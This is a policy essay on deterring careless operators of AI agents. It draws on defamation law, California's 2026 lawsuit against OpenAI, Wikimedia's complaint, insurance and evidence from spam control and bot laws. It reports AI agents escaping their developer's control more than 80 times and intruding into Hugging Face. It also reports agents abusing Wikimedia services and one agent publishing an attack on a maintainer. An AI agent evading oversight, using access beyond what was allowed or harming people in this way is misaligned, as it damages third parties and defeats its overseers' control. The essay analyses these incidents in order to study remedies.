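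Such a duty also gives a platform a reason to remove too much if it can be fined for leaving up an illegal post but not for removing a legal one. Critics of NetzDG predicted that platforms would do this. In the first half of 2018, Twitter acted on only about one in ten of the roughly 265,000 items reported to it under the law, though that figure doesn't show how many of the removals were mistakes.

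### Whether defamation law makes lies more believable

The threat of damages for defamation stops some lies, but it also discourages people from saying things that are true but hard to prove. *Free Speech and Cheap Talk* (Daniel Hemel and Ariel Porat, 2019) and *The Case Against Expanding Defamation Law* (Yonathan Arbel and Murat Mungan, 2019) add that defamation law also affects how readers judge what they read.

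If people can lie without penalty, sensible readers discount every accusation, including the true ones. The risk of having to pay damages for a lie makes accusations more believable. Hemel and Porat point out that this can encourage honest people to speak. But it also makes any remaining lies more believable, and Arbel and Mungan conclude that expanding defamation law could leave some victims worse off.

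For example, suppose readers see 100 accusations and know that 60 are true, so they believe each one with 60% confidence. A stricter law then cuts the false accusations from 40 to 20 without reducing the true ones. Now 60 of the remaining 80 are true, so readers believe each one with 75% confidence, including the 20 that are false.

If harm is proportional to readers' confidence that the accused is guilty, the stricter law still reduces total harm, because 20 victims at 75% confidence suffer less in total than 40 at 60%. But if employers reject anyone they think is at least 70% likely to be guilty, they would reject none of the falsely accused before the change and all 20 afterwards. Harm can also increase if readers overestimate how many lies the law prevents.

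Liability could make readers too trusting, which is a particular concern with AI agents because it would affect their operators unevenly. A company might check its agent's posts more carefully, while an anonymous hobbyist would carry on as before. If readers then came to trust agents in general, they would also believe more of what the hobbyist's agent invented. Readers could avoid this mistake if they could see which agents had an identifiable operator and trusted the others less. However, the argument is theoretical, and the size of these effects for AI-written text is unknown.

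### Lawsuits against critics

Defamation law can also silence people who have said nothing false. Even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend against, so a rich plaintiff can frighten a critic into deleting a post without winning a case. Lawyers call such a suit a SLAPP ("strategic lawsuit against public participation"). The Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia was facing more than 40 libel suits when she was murdered in 2017.

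Maintainers who criticise operators could face defamation suits too. A company might, for example, threaten to sue over a public list that says a named contributor "submitted AI slop". A volunteer who can't afford a lawyer may give in even if the statement is true, and stronger defamation law would then weaken public shaming as a sanction.

Most US states have laws against strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs). California's 1992 law lets a defendant ask the court early in a case to throw out a claim over speech on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show a probability of winning, and one who fails normally pays the defendant's legal fees. The European Union adopted a directive in 2024 that allows early dismissal of manifestly unfounded claims in cross-border cases. In England, the 2023 legislation covers only speech about economic crime.

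These laws would also help some careless operators. In California, the defendant's motion normally stops the parties from demanding evidence until the judge has ruled. Scott Shambaugh would have needed the operator's messages to MJ Rathbun to show how little supervision there was. The operator could have argued that the post concerned a public debate about AI contributions, and Shambaugh might then have had to show that his case was strong before he could see the best evidence for it. A judge can allow limited requests for evidence if there is good reason, and it would be sensible to allow them in a case like this.

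### California's case against OpenAI

The first major government lawsuit over runaway agents came on 16 November 2026, when California sued OpenAI over the July intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI makes the models, but it also operated the agents involved.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without enough safeguards or monitoring. It rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", partly because OpenAI had, in the preceding weeks, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and obstructed the state's investigation.

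The state claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights shared by the community. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the attorney general's office wrote, "The public should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves."

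OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state appeared to be singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also quotes him describing an "extensive and transparent effort" since July to deal with the problem, including detailed reports and stronger safeguards. The first part of his reply is awkward for OpenAI because it implies that the danger was foreseeable.

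California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), it is also seeking restitution, any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

The total depends on what a court counts as a violation. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, which is trivial for a company of this size. But courts have counted many more violations in cases about misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.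 The claims about OpenAI's public assurances could therefore cost it far more than the claims about the incidents.

In this case, the state avoids most of the obstacles a private victim faces. It knows who the defendant is, employs its own lawyers, and could subpoena OpenAI before suing. It doesn't have to show that a particular person lost money. The court has not yet ruled, so Lopez's conclusion that the case shows corporate liability can work is premature. The Unfair Competition Law would be harder to use against someone running an agent as a hobby, because it deals with business practices.

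### Wikimedia's complaint

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, also complained about OpenAI's agents, but in a public statement rather than a lawsuit. On 5 October 2026 it reported that the agents had made test edits in areas that readers don't see, changed the settings of a citation tool, and tried and failed to misuse a note-taking service. They had also made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of a Wikimedia service in May. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, notes that the agents had not followed Wikipedia's rules on disclosing bots and getting them approved.

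Wikimedia found no sign that the agents had stolen data and objected mainly to the cost. Muncaster (2026), in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*, quotes Wikimedia's chief product and technology officer, Selena Deckelmann: "We are already paying for costs that come with the increased activity." She also complained about the effort needed to investigate the activity and work out who was responsible. Wikimedia wants AI companies to monitor their agents and make them easy for website owners to identify, so that the owners can decide how to deal with them.

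OpenAI did not respond to Greig's requests for comment. Greig also reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico on the day of the statement that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers. Altman was speaking about AI in general, but his remark is relevant to this dispute because Wikimedia complains that it has to deal with the bad things while somebody else gets much of the benefit.

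A lawsuit by Wikimedia would not be straightforward. American website owners sometimes sue over unwanted traffic as a trespass on their computers. But in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court rejected such a claim over a former employee's mass emails because they had not damaged Intel's computers or disrupted their operation. Wikimedia could point to the outage, but it has said only that the agents may have contributed to it. The main federal hacking law requires intentional access without permission, which is hard to show if nobody told an agent to break in.

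Congress may close that gap. Lopez writes that on 1 October Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make the companies behind AI agents liable when the agents hack into other people's systems. Such a law would help a victim like Hugging Face, but it would do less for a website whose problem is millions of requests for pages that anyone may read.

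### What OpenAI changed, and when

OpenAI announced most of its changes before California sued.

| Date in 2026 | Pressure on OpenAI | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| July | News of the Hugging Face intrusion | Public admission on 21 July |
| August | Letter from a coalition of 15 states | New safeguards announced on 18 August |
| September | California opens an investigation and, on 30 September, serves a subpoena | Training and evaluation of its most capable models paused from 20 September |
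| October | Senate bill and Wikimedia's statement | Pause ends on 1 October |
| November | California sues on 16 November | Description of current safeguards on 18 November |

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for stronger safeguards: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model might have reached the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, went further, arguing that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing certain training runs.

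OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* two days after the lawsuit, but much of what it describes predated the lawsuit. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) lists the measures, which include training models without live internet access and automatically pausing work if a model gets online. The September pause began because OpenAI's own monitors caught a research model gaining limited internet access, and there is no sign that a legal threat prompted it.

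The lawsuit did not cause these changes, but the prospect of one may have contributed. City & State PA (2026) reported in August that 15 states were demanding answers from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that the coalition had warned the company it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. At least eight states were also suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot. The company therefore had good reason to fix its safeguards before a judge examined them. Embarrassed staff, worried customers and a serious technical problem gave it other reasons, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each one mattered.

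The investigation had a clearer effect on what the public knows. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but told investigators about more than 80. Two months of press coverage and criticism had not revealed the higher figure. But the case may also lead companies to say less. California is using OpenAI's safety promises as evidence of deception, and a cautious competitor could respond by promising less instead of supervising its agents more.

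### Whether insurance would make operators more careful

Large companies usually insure themselves against lawsuits, but insurers are becoming wary of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Ordinary business liability insurance covers libel under "personal and advertising injury", and one of the new exclusions removes only that part of the cover for claims arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for some management and professional policies.

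An insurance exclusion makes a business more careful if it has money to lose and reads its policy. The business would have to pay any damages itself, and probably its lawyers too, since liability insurers normally cover both. A hobbyist may not notice any difference, because a standard American home insurance policy doesn't cover libel unless the owner has paid extra. Exclusions also make victims less likely to be paid, particularly by small businesses.

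There is fairly good evidence that insurance makes drivers more careless. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) studied US states from 1970 to 1998, when many made car insurance compulsory or introduced no-fault systems, which limit drivers' liability for the accidents they cause. They found that wider insurance coverage increased traffic deaths, and estimated that the reduction in liability under no-fault laws raised them by about 6%. The study is also some of the best evidence that liability affects careless people and not just malicious ones. But drivers are easy to identify after a crash, and most know that they could be sued.

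Shavell's point that insurers need to observe how careful a customer is applies to AI agents too, but observation alone would not be enough, because insurance can only pass on the incentive that the underlying liability creates. In the running example, only 5% of victims collect, so an insurer expects to pay out $20 a month for an unsupervised agent. Even if it could check whether the operator was supervising the agent, it would have no reason to offer more than a $20 discount for supervision that costs $250.

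If every victim instead collects in full, expected payouts on an unsupervised agent are $400 a month, and an insurer could offer a discount large enough to pay for supervision. Compulsory insurance would then give even an operator with only $10,000 to lose a reason to supervise, although its own expected loss of $200 would not have justified the cost. But if the insurer can't tell who is supervising, it has to charge everyone the same, so operators save nothing by taking care. Insurance then makes wealthy operators less careful than they would be without it.

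California already bars insurers from covering an insured person's wilful acts but lets them cover negligence, so an operator could insure against libel claims arising from carelessness but not from malice. Insurers also may not pay penalties or restitution when the state attorney general sues under the Unfair Competition Law. If California wins either from OpenAI, the company will have to pay it itself.

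Some specialist firms are trying to show insurers how AI agents are supervised. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in the United States, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and independent audits. That could work for businesses whose customers demand proof of insurance. But nobody asks a person running OpenClaw at home for such proof, and an audit would be a far greater burden than reading what the agent is about to post.

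## Spam control: where shaming, blocking and law were all tried

People have used shaming, blocking and lawsuits against email spam for more than twenty years. Spammers write the messages to make money, but many of the computers that send spam have belonged to people and companies who failed to secure them and didn't know that a criminal was in control. These owners are careless in much the same way as someone who leaves an AI agent unsupervised, so the evidence about them is more relevant to agents than the evidence about spammers.

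### Why tiny costs defeat small sanctions

In 2008, computer scientists infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers (a "botnet"), and changed the links in some of its spam to point to a copy of an online pharmacy. Over 26 days, the part of the network the scientists could influence sent almost 350 million advertisements for the pharmacy. Only 28 people tried to buy anything, and their orders would have totaled $2,731.88, less than a thousandth of a cent per message.

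Paying someone else to send that much spam would have cost more than $25,000, so the researchers suspected that Storm's owners were advertising their own business. The researchers had reached only about 1.5% of the network. If the rest did equally well all year, the pharmacy spam would bring in about $3.5 million, though they warned that this assumption was risky.

When sending costs almost nothing, a filter that stops nine messages out of ten gives the spammer a reason to send ten times as many. Blocklists did not stop spammers either. Researchers found that 81% of the hijacked computers that reported back to them appeared on a major blocklist, most of them before the researchers saw them receive any orders to send spam. The Storm botnet kept operating anyway. A few years later, criminals were selling hijacked computers for about $200 per thousand in Western countries and $5 to $10 per thousand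 in Asia. Replacing a blocked computer therefore cost 20 cents at most, so blocklisting was a tiny penalty even though spammers were almost certain to suffer it.

Such thin margins also leave spammers vulnerable to small cost increases. If every message had cost Storm's owners an extra thousandth of a cent, the campaign would have lost money. Some experts proposed an email tax for this reason, but nobody found a practical way to collect one.

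A hobbyist's agent is also cheap to run and replace. But a hobbyist who earns nothing from an agent has no reason to multiply its output when people ignore it, and may give up after a minor inconvenience that a spammer would tolerate for the profit. However, making the agent unprofitable would not deter that hobbyist.

### The CAN-SPAM Act

The United States has regulated spam nationally since 1 January 2004, when the CAN-SPAM Act took effect. The Act allows companies to send unsolicited advertisements if they use accurate routing information and a subject line that doesn't deceive, identify the message as an advertisement, give a postal address, and offer a working way to opt out of further messages. Senders must also label sexually explicit material.

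People who receive spam can't sue under the CAN-SPAM Act. Only the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and internet providers can, according to *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2015). The commission is short of money, and providers have little to gain from suing because their customers bear most of the cost of spam. Critics nicknamed the law the "YOU-CAN-SPAM Act", according to Krebs on Security (2017), a site that covers online crime. The law also stops states from passing stronger anti-spam laws. Critics often say that nobody enforces it, although the commission has brought quite a few civil suits.

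Few spammers obeyed the law. One researcher examined 1,133 advertisements that reached five email accounts in June 2004 and checked each for a descriptive subject line, a postal address and a working opt-out. Only 14.3% had all three. In a second sample of 801 messages from autumn 2006, 5.7% did. The test was a little stricter than the law, which bans deceptive subject lines but doesn't require descriptive ones. But the share with a working opt-out, a requirement much less open to interpretation, also fell from 35.5% to 11.5%.

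Honest subject lines would have made spam easy to filter, and honouring opt-outs would have shrunk spammers' mailing lists, so obeying the law would have ruined many spammers' business. Supervising an agent takes some time, but a hobbyist who does it can continue the hobby. A law that spammers ignored might therefore still persuade some hobbyists who knew about it.

### Whether prosecutions reduced spam

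A 2009 analysis of messages from 1998 to 2008 found no change in the trend in spam volume when the CAN-SPAM Act took effect at the start of 2004. But this kind of comparison can only detect a sudden change, and spam was growing along with the internet.

Kigerl's later study, *Deterring Spammers*, tested whether thirteen monthly measures of enforcement, taken from news reports, predicted how much spam people received. It used about 5.5 million spam messages received between March 1998 and November 2013. Months with more trials and convictions tended to precede months with less spam. Fines made no detectable difference, which Kigerl attributes to the high incomes of many spammers.

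The results for jail were mixed. A higher number of news reports of spammers being detained was associated with more spam, but a higher total number of days in detention was associated with less. Kigerl suggests that brief detentions made the punishment look trivial and emboldened other spammers, and recommends longer sentences.

These are correlations, and when thirteen measures are tested, one or two may seem to matter by chance. Kigerl attributes the effect of long detention to deterrence, but it could equally be incapacitation. At times a few senders sent a large share of all spam, so locking up even one could have visibly reduced the total. The study gives some support to the view that enforcement matters more than the existence of a law, but no reason to think that a hobbyist would be as indifferent to fines as a rich spammer.

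### Sanford Wallace's unpaid judgments

A huge court award did not deter Sanford Wallace, an American known as the "Spam King". In May 2008 a court ordered Wallace and an associate to pay the social network MySpace about $230 million. Six months later he began a new campaign on Facebook, using roughly 500,000 compromised accounts to send more than 27 million spam messages.

Facebook sued Wallace, and in October 2009 a judge ordered him to pay the company $711 million. Nearly all of that was for some 14.2 million violations of the CAN-SPAM Act, at $50 each. Wallace had filed for bankruptcy that June. Facebook said it didn't expect to receive most of the money but hoped the award would deter others.

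The MySpace judgment had not deterred Wallace himself. Creditors could not collect from him, so owing another $711 million cost him nothing. Prosecutors later charged him over the Facebook campaign, and in 2016 a judge sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. Prosecutors could not use that threat against most careless operators, because Wallace's crimes involved deliberately breaking into accounts and disobeying a court order.

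### Canada's stricter law

Canada's anti-spam law took effect on 1 July 2014. It requires businesses to have a person's consent before they send advertising, although a recent purchase can count as consent. The maximum penalty per violation is C$10 million for a company and C$1 million for an individual.

In 2015 the email security company Cloudmark reported that spam sent from Canada had fallen by 37% after the law took effect, and that Canadians were receiving 29% less email of all kinds. The second figure includes legitimate email, so it probably reflects Canadian businesses trimming their mailing lists more than criminals sending less spam. The figures also lack a comparison country, so something else may have caused part of the fall. But a consent rule would plausibly affect companies with a Canadian address and a reputation to protect the most.

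The penalties have been far below the maximum. The regulator announced a C$1.1 million penalty in 2015 against Compu-Finder, a company that sold training courses, and cut it to C$200,000 in 2017. Canadians were due to gain the right to sue spammers themselves that July, but the government suspended the change shortly beforehand after businesses objected. There is therefore no Canadian evidence on whether lawsuits by recipients would have deterred spammers.

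Both countries' laws cover only commercial messages. The AI Village agent that sent Rob Pike an unwanted thank-you note wasn't advertising anything, and neither is an agent that emails maintainers about its code. A legislature would have to extend these laws to noncommercial messages to use them against careless agents like these, which would raise harder questions about free speech.

### Blocklists

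A blocklist is a shared list of network addresses that have sent spam or are likely to. When a computer tries to deliver a message, the receiving mail server looks up that computer's address on the list, usually within a fraction of a second. If the address is there, the server can refuse the message before receiving its contents or filter it more strictly. The best-known lists come from Spamhaus, a non-profit founded in London. One of them covers addresses, such as those of ordinary home connections, that should not deliver email directly to other people's servers.

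Thousands of mail servers use the same blocklists, so a listing amounts to a ban from much of the email system. If a hosting company ignores complaints about a spammer, Spamhaus may list more of the company's addresses, including ones used by other customers, whose email then stops arriving. This is unfair to those customers, but it gives the company a good reason to remove the spammer, since it could lose their business.

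Spammers and marketers sometimes sue those who block them. In 2006, e360 Insight, an email marketing company in Illinois, sued Spamhaus for defamation and interfering with its business by listing it as a spammer. Spamhaus argued that an American court had no authority over it and stopped defending the case, so the judge awarded e360 $11.7 million by default. An appeals court told the judge to reconsider the amount, and in 2010 he reduced it to $27,002. The following year the appeals court cut the award to $3, because e360 had failed to prove what the listing had cost it.

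Spamhaus survived, but the dispute lasted five years. Volunteers who list people for submitting AI slop would find it harder to ignore a court in their own country. Their lists are also less useful than Spamhaus's, because every email arrives from a network address that the sender can't easily fake, while maintainers see only a username when someone contributes through GitHub.

### The McColo shutdown

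In November 2008, opponents of spam cut off one of its largest sources. McColo, a hosting company in California, rented servers to criminals who used them to control botnets, and complaints to the company had achieved nothing. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) describes how the Washington Post took its findings to Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet. Both withdrew their service, and on 11 November six major botnets lost contact with the servers that controlled them.

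Spam fell immediately, though estimates of how far varied widely. Google's *2008* (2009) reported a 70% drop in the spam reaching its business email service. Spamhaus saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60%, and said that some of the lower estimates probably came from people who counted only the spam that got past blocklists.

Clayton checked the records of a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers and found the same sudden fall. The spam that disappeared was disproportionately the kind that simple defences already caught. Before the shutdown, the provider rejected up to 900,000 messages a day because they were addressed to people who didn't exist, and afterwards it rejected about 50,000. Customers with good filters therefore noticed less improvement than the headline figures suggested.

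Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) reported that spam had returned to its previous volume by the second half of March 2009. Google thought that spammers might be building sturdier botnets, or holding back some of their capacity to avoid drawing attention to another host. Spam recovered even faster after later shutdowns. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reported that it recovered within a month of the shutdown of the provider 3FN, and within two days of the shutdown of another, Real Host. Security experts then started taking botnets offline directly, but spammers could buy or rent others.

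| Shutdown | Time for spam to recover |
|---|---|
| McColo, November 2008 | About four months |
| 3FN, 2009 | Less than a month |
| Real Host, 2009 | Two days |

The McColo shutdown succeeded in incapacitating spammers for four months, which spared people an enormous amount of spam at almost no public expense. But there is no sign that it deterred the spammers, who used the time to rebuild.

The botnet operators rebuilt because the business was worth millions of dollars. A hobbyist whose hosting company closes their account has much less reason to start again, so cutting off a host might keep a careless operator's agent offline for longer than it stopped the botnets. But a shutdown on McColo's scale would be hard to achieve, because many botnets depended on that one disreputable company, while hobbyists run their agents on home computers or rent servers from ordinary companies with millions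 of innocent customers.

### Google and Yahoo's rules for bulk senders

Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have set conditions for anyone who emails their users in bulk. Google applies its full rules to those who send about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. These senders must use technical standards that prove which domain a message comes from, let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click, and keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%. Google may send a violator's messages to the spam folder or refuse them.

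Google later reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a reduction of 265 billion. Microsoft introduced similar requirements for its Outlook service in May 2025, and Google began rejecting more non-compliant messages that November.

The 65% figure measures compliance with a technical requirement. Spam did not necessarily fall by as much, because a spammer can register a domain and authenticate messages from it. But the rules made many legitimate companies fix neglected email systems within months, which the CAN-SPAM Act had never done. Enforcement required no lawsuits, because companies that send newsletters badly want to reach Gmail users, and Google can check every message automatically, so a violation is almost certain to have consequences.

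The threshold is far too high for most agents. AI Village's agents averaged roughly 21 emails a day, and with so few messages, one or two complaints would be weak evidence about the sender anyway. A complaint limit could still be useful on other platforms. GitHub, for example, could restrict an account once several unrelated projects had marked its contributions as slop, so maintainers wouldn't have to ban it one project at a time.

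### Cutting off the money

Most spam advertised something, and the buyers nearly always paid by credit card. For a 2011 study, researchers bought goods from websites that spam had advertised and noted which banks took the money. The 76 purchases for which they had payment details went through only 13 banks. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

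The concentration mattered because banks were hard to replace. The table shows roughly what it cost a spammer at the time to recover from losing each part of the business.

| What the spammer lost | Cost of replacing it |
|---|---|
| A hijacked computer | 20 cents or less |
| A web address | A few dollars, within minutes |
| A rented server at a host that ignored complaints | From about $30 a month |
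| An account with a bank that accepted card payments | Several days to weeks, and possibly hundreds of thousands of dollars |

The last figure is so high because banks withheld part of a risky merchant's income, commonly 10% for three to six months, to cover possible refunds. A merchant who lost the account could lose all the withheld money. A ban deters only if the account is expensive to replace, as these merchant accounts were.

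Companies whose products spammers were counterfeiting soon put this to use. They bought a fake product, learned which bank had processed the payment, and complained to Visa or MasterCard. According to Krebs on Security (2012), the card company then warned the bank, which faced rising fines if it neither contested the complaint nor acted on it. In June 2011, Visa also classified online pharmacies as high-risk and required more checks on them.

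*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani et al., 2012) followed 40 sales networks for two years. These networks ran the online shops and paid spammers a commission, typically 40% of each pharmacy sale. A focused campaign against sellers of counterfeit software decimated their credit card sales. The campaign against pharmacies was less carefully executed and less effective, though some networks closed and others turned to riskier ways of taking payment. The surviving merchants also developed countermeasures.

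Acting against the banks is probably the most effective measure against spam for which there is good evidence, and it worked without identifying any spammers. The banks could lose their licences and the card companies could fine them, so the penalties fell on businesses that couldn't disappear.

Blocking spammers' payments depended entirely on their need to sell something. A hobbyist's agent takes no payments, but it does spend money, usually with one of a few companies that provide language models. Those companies can close an account, as a bank can. The comparison with banks fails in two ways. A hobbyist who loses one model provider can sign up with another in minutes, or avoid them all by running a free model at home. And no organisation has the power over model providers that Visa has over banks, so a provider that ignores complaints about its customers' agents pays no fine.

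### Publishing who sends the most spam

A company whose computers send spam usually has a security problem it hasn't noticed. The problem may not harm its own staff, since the messages go to other people. Andrew Whinston, an economist at the University of Texas at Austin, and several co-authors tested whether publicity would make such companies more careful.

Tang, Linden and colleagues created SpamRankings.net, a website that listed the organisations whose networks sent the most spam. *Reputation as Public Policy for Internet Security* compared networks in eight countries, some of which appeared in the public rankings. Publication reduced outgoing spam by about 16%. The researchers did not assign the networks at random, so other differences between them may have contributed.

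A later experiment avoided this problem. In *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations’ Outbound Spam Volume?*, He, Lee and colleagues (2016) randomly divided 7,919 American organisations into three groups. One group received private reports comparing their spam with that of others in the same industry. The second received the reports and also appeared on a public website, and the third received nothing. Public reporting significantly reduced spam among organisations that had sent a lot of it at the start. Private reports alone had no comparable effect. The researchers also found signs that organisations responded to how others in their industry were doing.

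The difference between the private and public groups is the most useful result. If the companies had only lacked information about the problem, a private report should have been enough to fix it. Many seem to have also needed the embarrassment, or the fear that customers would see the list. A separate experiment gives a little more support to the idea that information helps, or at least information combined with rankings. Researchers alerted 631 firms in six Asian countries and regions to their security problems by email and through websites, and did not alert another 631. The alerted firms later sent less spam by one of the available measures.

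This is some of the best evidence that shaming works on the careless, since nobody in these organisations wanted to send spam. It also fits the finding that publicity about workplace safety violations improved safety at other employers. But the effect was limited to organisations that sent a lot of spam. The researchers could also name the organisations because public registers show which one holds each block of network addresses, whereas no such register connects a GitHub username to a person.

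Shaming could target companies instead. According to the McCombs School of Business' *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, Whinston wanted the government to fund an independent body that would monitor companies' security and publicise the worst offenders. A similar body could publish how many complaints each hosting company or model provider received about its customers' agents and how quickly it responded. It would need to adjust for company size so that large companies didn't rank worst just because they had more customers.

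### Quarantining careless owners

The closest parallel to a careless operator is the owner of a camera, router or other household device infected with malicious software called Mirai. Infected devices search the internet for others to infect, and criminals use them to knock websites offline, but the owner rarely notices. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) worked with a European internet provider to find out what would make these owners act.

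Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 of the provider's infected customers to three groups. The provider quarantined one group, limiting their home connections to 41 approved websites, including online banking and webmail. Anyone who tried to visit another site saw a page explaining the infection and how to remove it. Everyone in the quarantined group also received this explanation by email. A second group received only the email, and the third heard nothing for two weeks.

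| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine and email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

The email made no measurable difference. Most devices became clean even when customers received no notice, at least partly because restarting a device removes Mirai. The share of customers who remained infected is therefore a fairer measure of the quarantine. It was 26% among those who heard nothing and 8% among those in quarantine. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were small, so the true effect could be much larger or smaller.

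Quarantine itself prevents harm through incapacitation, because an infected device can't reach other computers during it. But the researchers counted a customer as clean only if the infection also stayed away for another three weeks, so most of these customers had solved the problem, not just lost their connection temporarily.

Customers didn't have to understand the problem to solve it. In interviews, many described running antivirus software on a PC, which does nothing for an infected camera. Clearer instructions made no noticeable difference. Before the experiment, the provider had quarantined 97 customers using a more technical message, and 88% of them were clean after two weeks. Only five of the 97 had another infection in the following five months.

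Customers could also usually leave quarantine at once by filling in a form to say what they had done, and nobody checked whether it was true. The provider withdrew this option from people who were back in quarantine twice within 30 days. In a separate study of 1,208 quarantined customers, Çetin, Altena and colleagues found that 71% cleaned up during their first quarantine, even though they could leave without doing so. That study had no untreated group, and some of these customers would have become clean anyway.

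These customers had not meant to harm anyone, gained nothing from the infection, and mostly dealt with it once it interrupted their day. Many people who run agents carelessly may be similar. A warning posted on the agent's GitHub account is like the email that made no difference, or worse if only the agent reads it. If the model provider suspended the agent instead, the operator would see that it had stopped and find out why when they logged in. The provider could restore access once the operator explained what went wrong and what they had changed, and could make access harder to regain after each further complaint.

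An operator would mind losing an agent less than a family minds losing its internet connection, and some operators would not notice for days. The delay would do no harm, since a suspended agent can't bother anyone. A more serious difference is that an operator can switch to another provider, while a household usually has only one internet connection. Switching would be easy for someone like MJ Rathbun's operator, who was already using several providers. Most careless operators don't have several set up, though, and they would at least learn about the complaint before they switched.

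The main difficulty with quarantine is getting providers to use it. Çetin and colleagues expect it to be hard to extend to more internet providers because they have little incentive. The provider has to answer calls from annoyed customers, while the benefit goes to strangers elsewhere on the internet. Even the company in the study never quarantined its business customers or those of its cheaper brand. A model provider is in the same position, since it earns money from every message an agent writes and the maintainers who have to read those messages are not its customers.

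## Laws on bots: disclosure, ticket buying, robocalls and prior approval

Governments and websites were regulating automated accounts long before anyone could run an AI agent at home. Some rules require a bot to identify itself, while others prohibit particular uses of bots or let people claim money for each unwanted contact. Wikipedia goes further by requiring permission before a bot starts work.

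| Rule | Who has the duty | Who enforces it | Known enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law (2019) | Whoever uses the bot | Probably only public prosecutors | None reported |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act (August 2026) | Mainly suppliers of AI systems | National regulators | Too recent to judge |
| US BOTS Act (2016) | Ticket buyers and resellers | Federal Trade Commission and states | At least seven federal cases, the first three in 2021 |
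| US robocall law (1991) | Callers and, increasingly, phone carriers | Recipients, states and federal agencies | Thousands of private lawsuits, and large fines that mostly went unpaid |
| Wikipedia's bot policy | The bot's operator | Volunteers | Routine |

### California's disclosure law

California's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), in force since July 2019, makes it unlawful to use a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the person using the bot also intends to deceive them about the content of the message and is trying to encourage a purchase or sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable. The law defines "online platform" as a site with at least 10 million monthly American visitors, but the prohibition doesn't use that term, so it covers small sites too.

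Careless operators rarely intend to deceive anyone, because they don't know what their agents are writing. The attack on Scott Shambaugh by the agent MJ Rathbun would have been lawful under this statute anyway, because the blog was openly the work of an AI, had nothing to sell and didn't concern an election.

California's law doesn't specify who enforces it or what the penalty is. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Siri* (2018) suggested the state could enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, but predicted that intent would be hard to prove. ABTL (2019), an article in a journal for business trial lawyers, said courts would probably not let private citizens sue. Legislators expected enforcement to cost the state tens of thousands of dollars, which the article interpreted as less than one full-time lawyer. The Daily Beast's *It's Now Illegal for Some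 Bots to Pretend to Be Human* raised the question of how California would enforce the law against offenders who lived elsewhere. Five years after the law took effect, *Sleeper Social Bots* (2024), a study of political bots, found that "a pathway to enforcement remains unclear".

No enforcement action has become public. Some companies may have labelled their bots anyway, since a label costs almost nothing, but nobody seems to have measured this.

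The law also leaves nobody responsible for finding undisclosed bots, and its final text imposes no duty on hosting companies or internet providers. The digital rights group EFF persuaded legislators to drop a provision that it believed would have led to the removal of lawful posts by humans and threatened anonymity.

In 2025 Assemblymember Lori Wilson proposed AB 410, a bill that would have broadened the law by removing its intent requirement and its limits to commerce and elections. Any bot that a reasonable person could mistake for a human would have had to identify itself in its first message and answer truthfully if asked. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) reports that Wilson agreed to exempt bots with some form of human oversight. The exemption would have given operators only a slight incentive to supervise their bots, because they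 could also comply by adding a one-line label without reading any of the posts.

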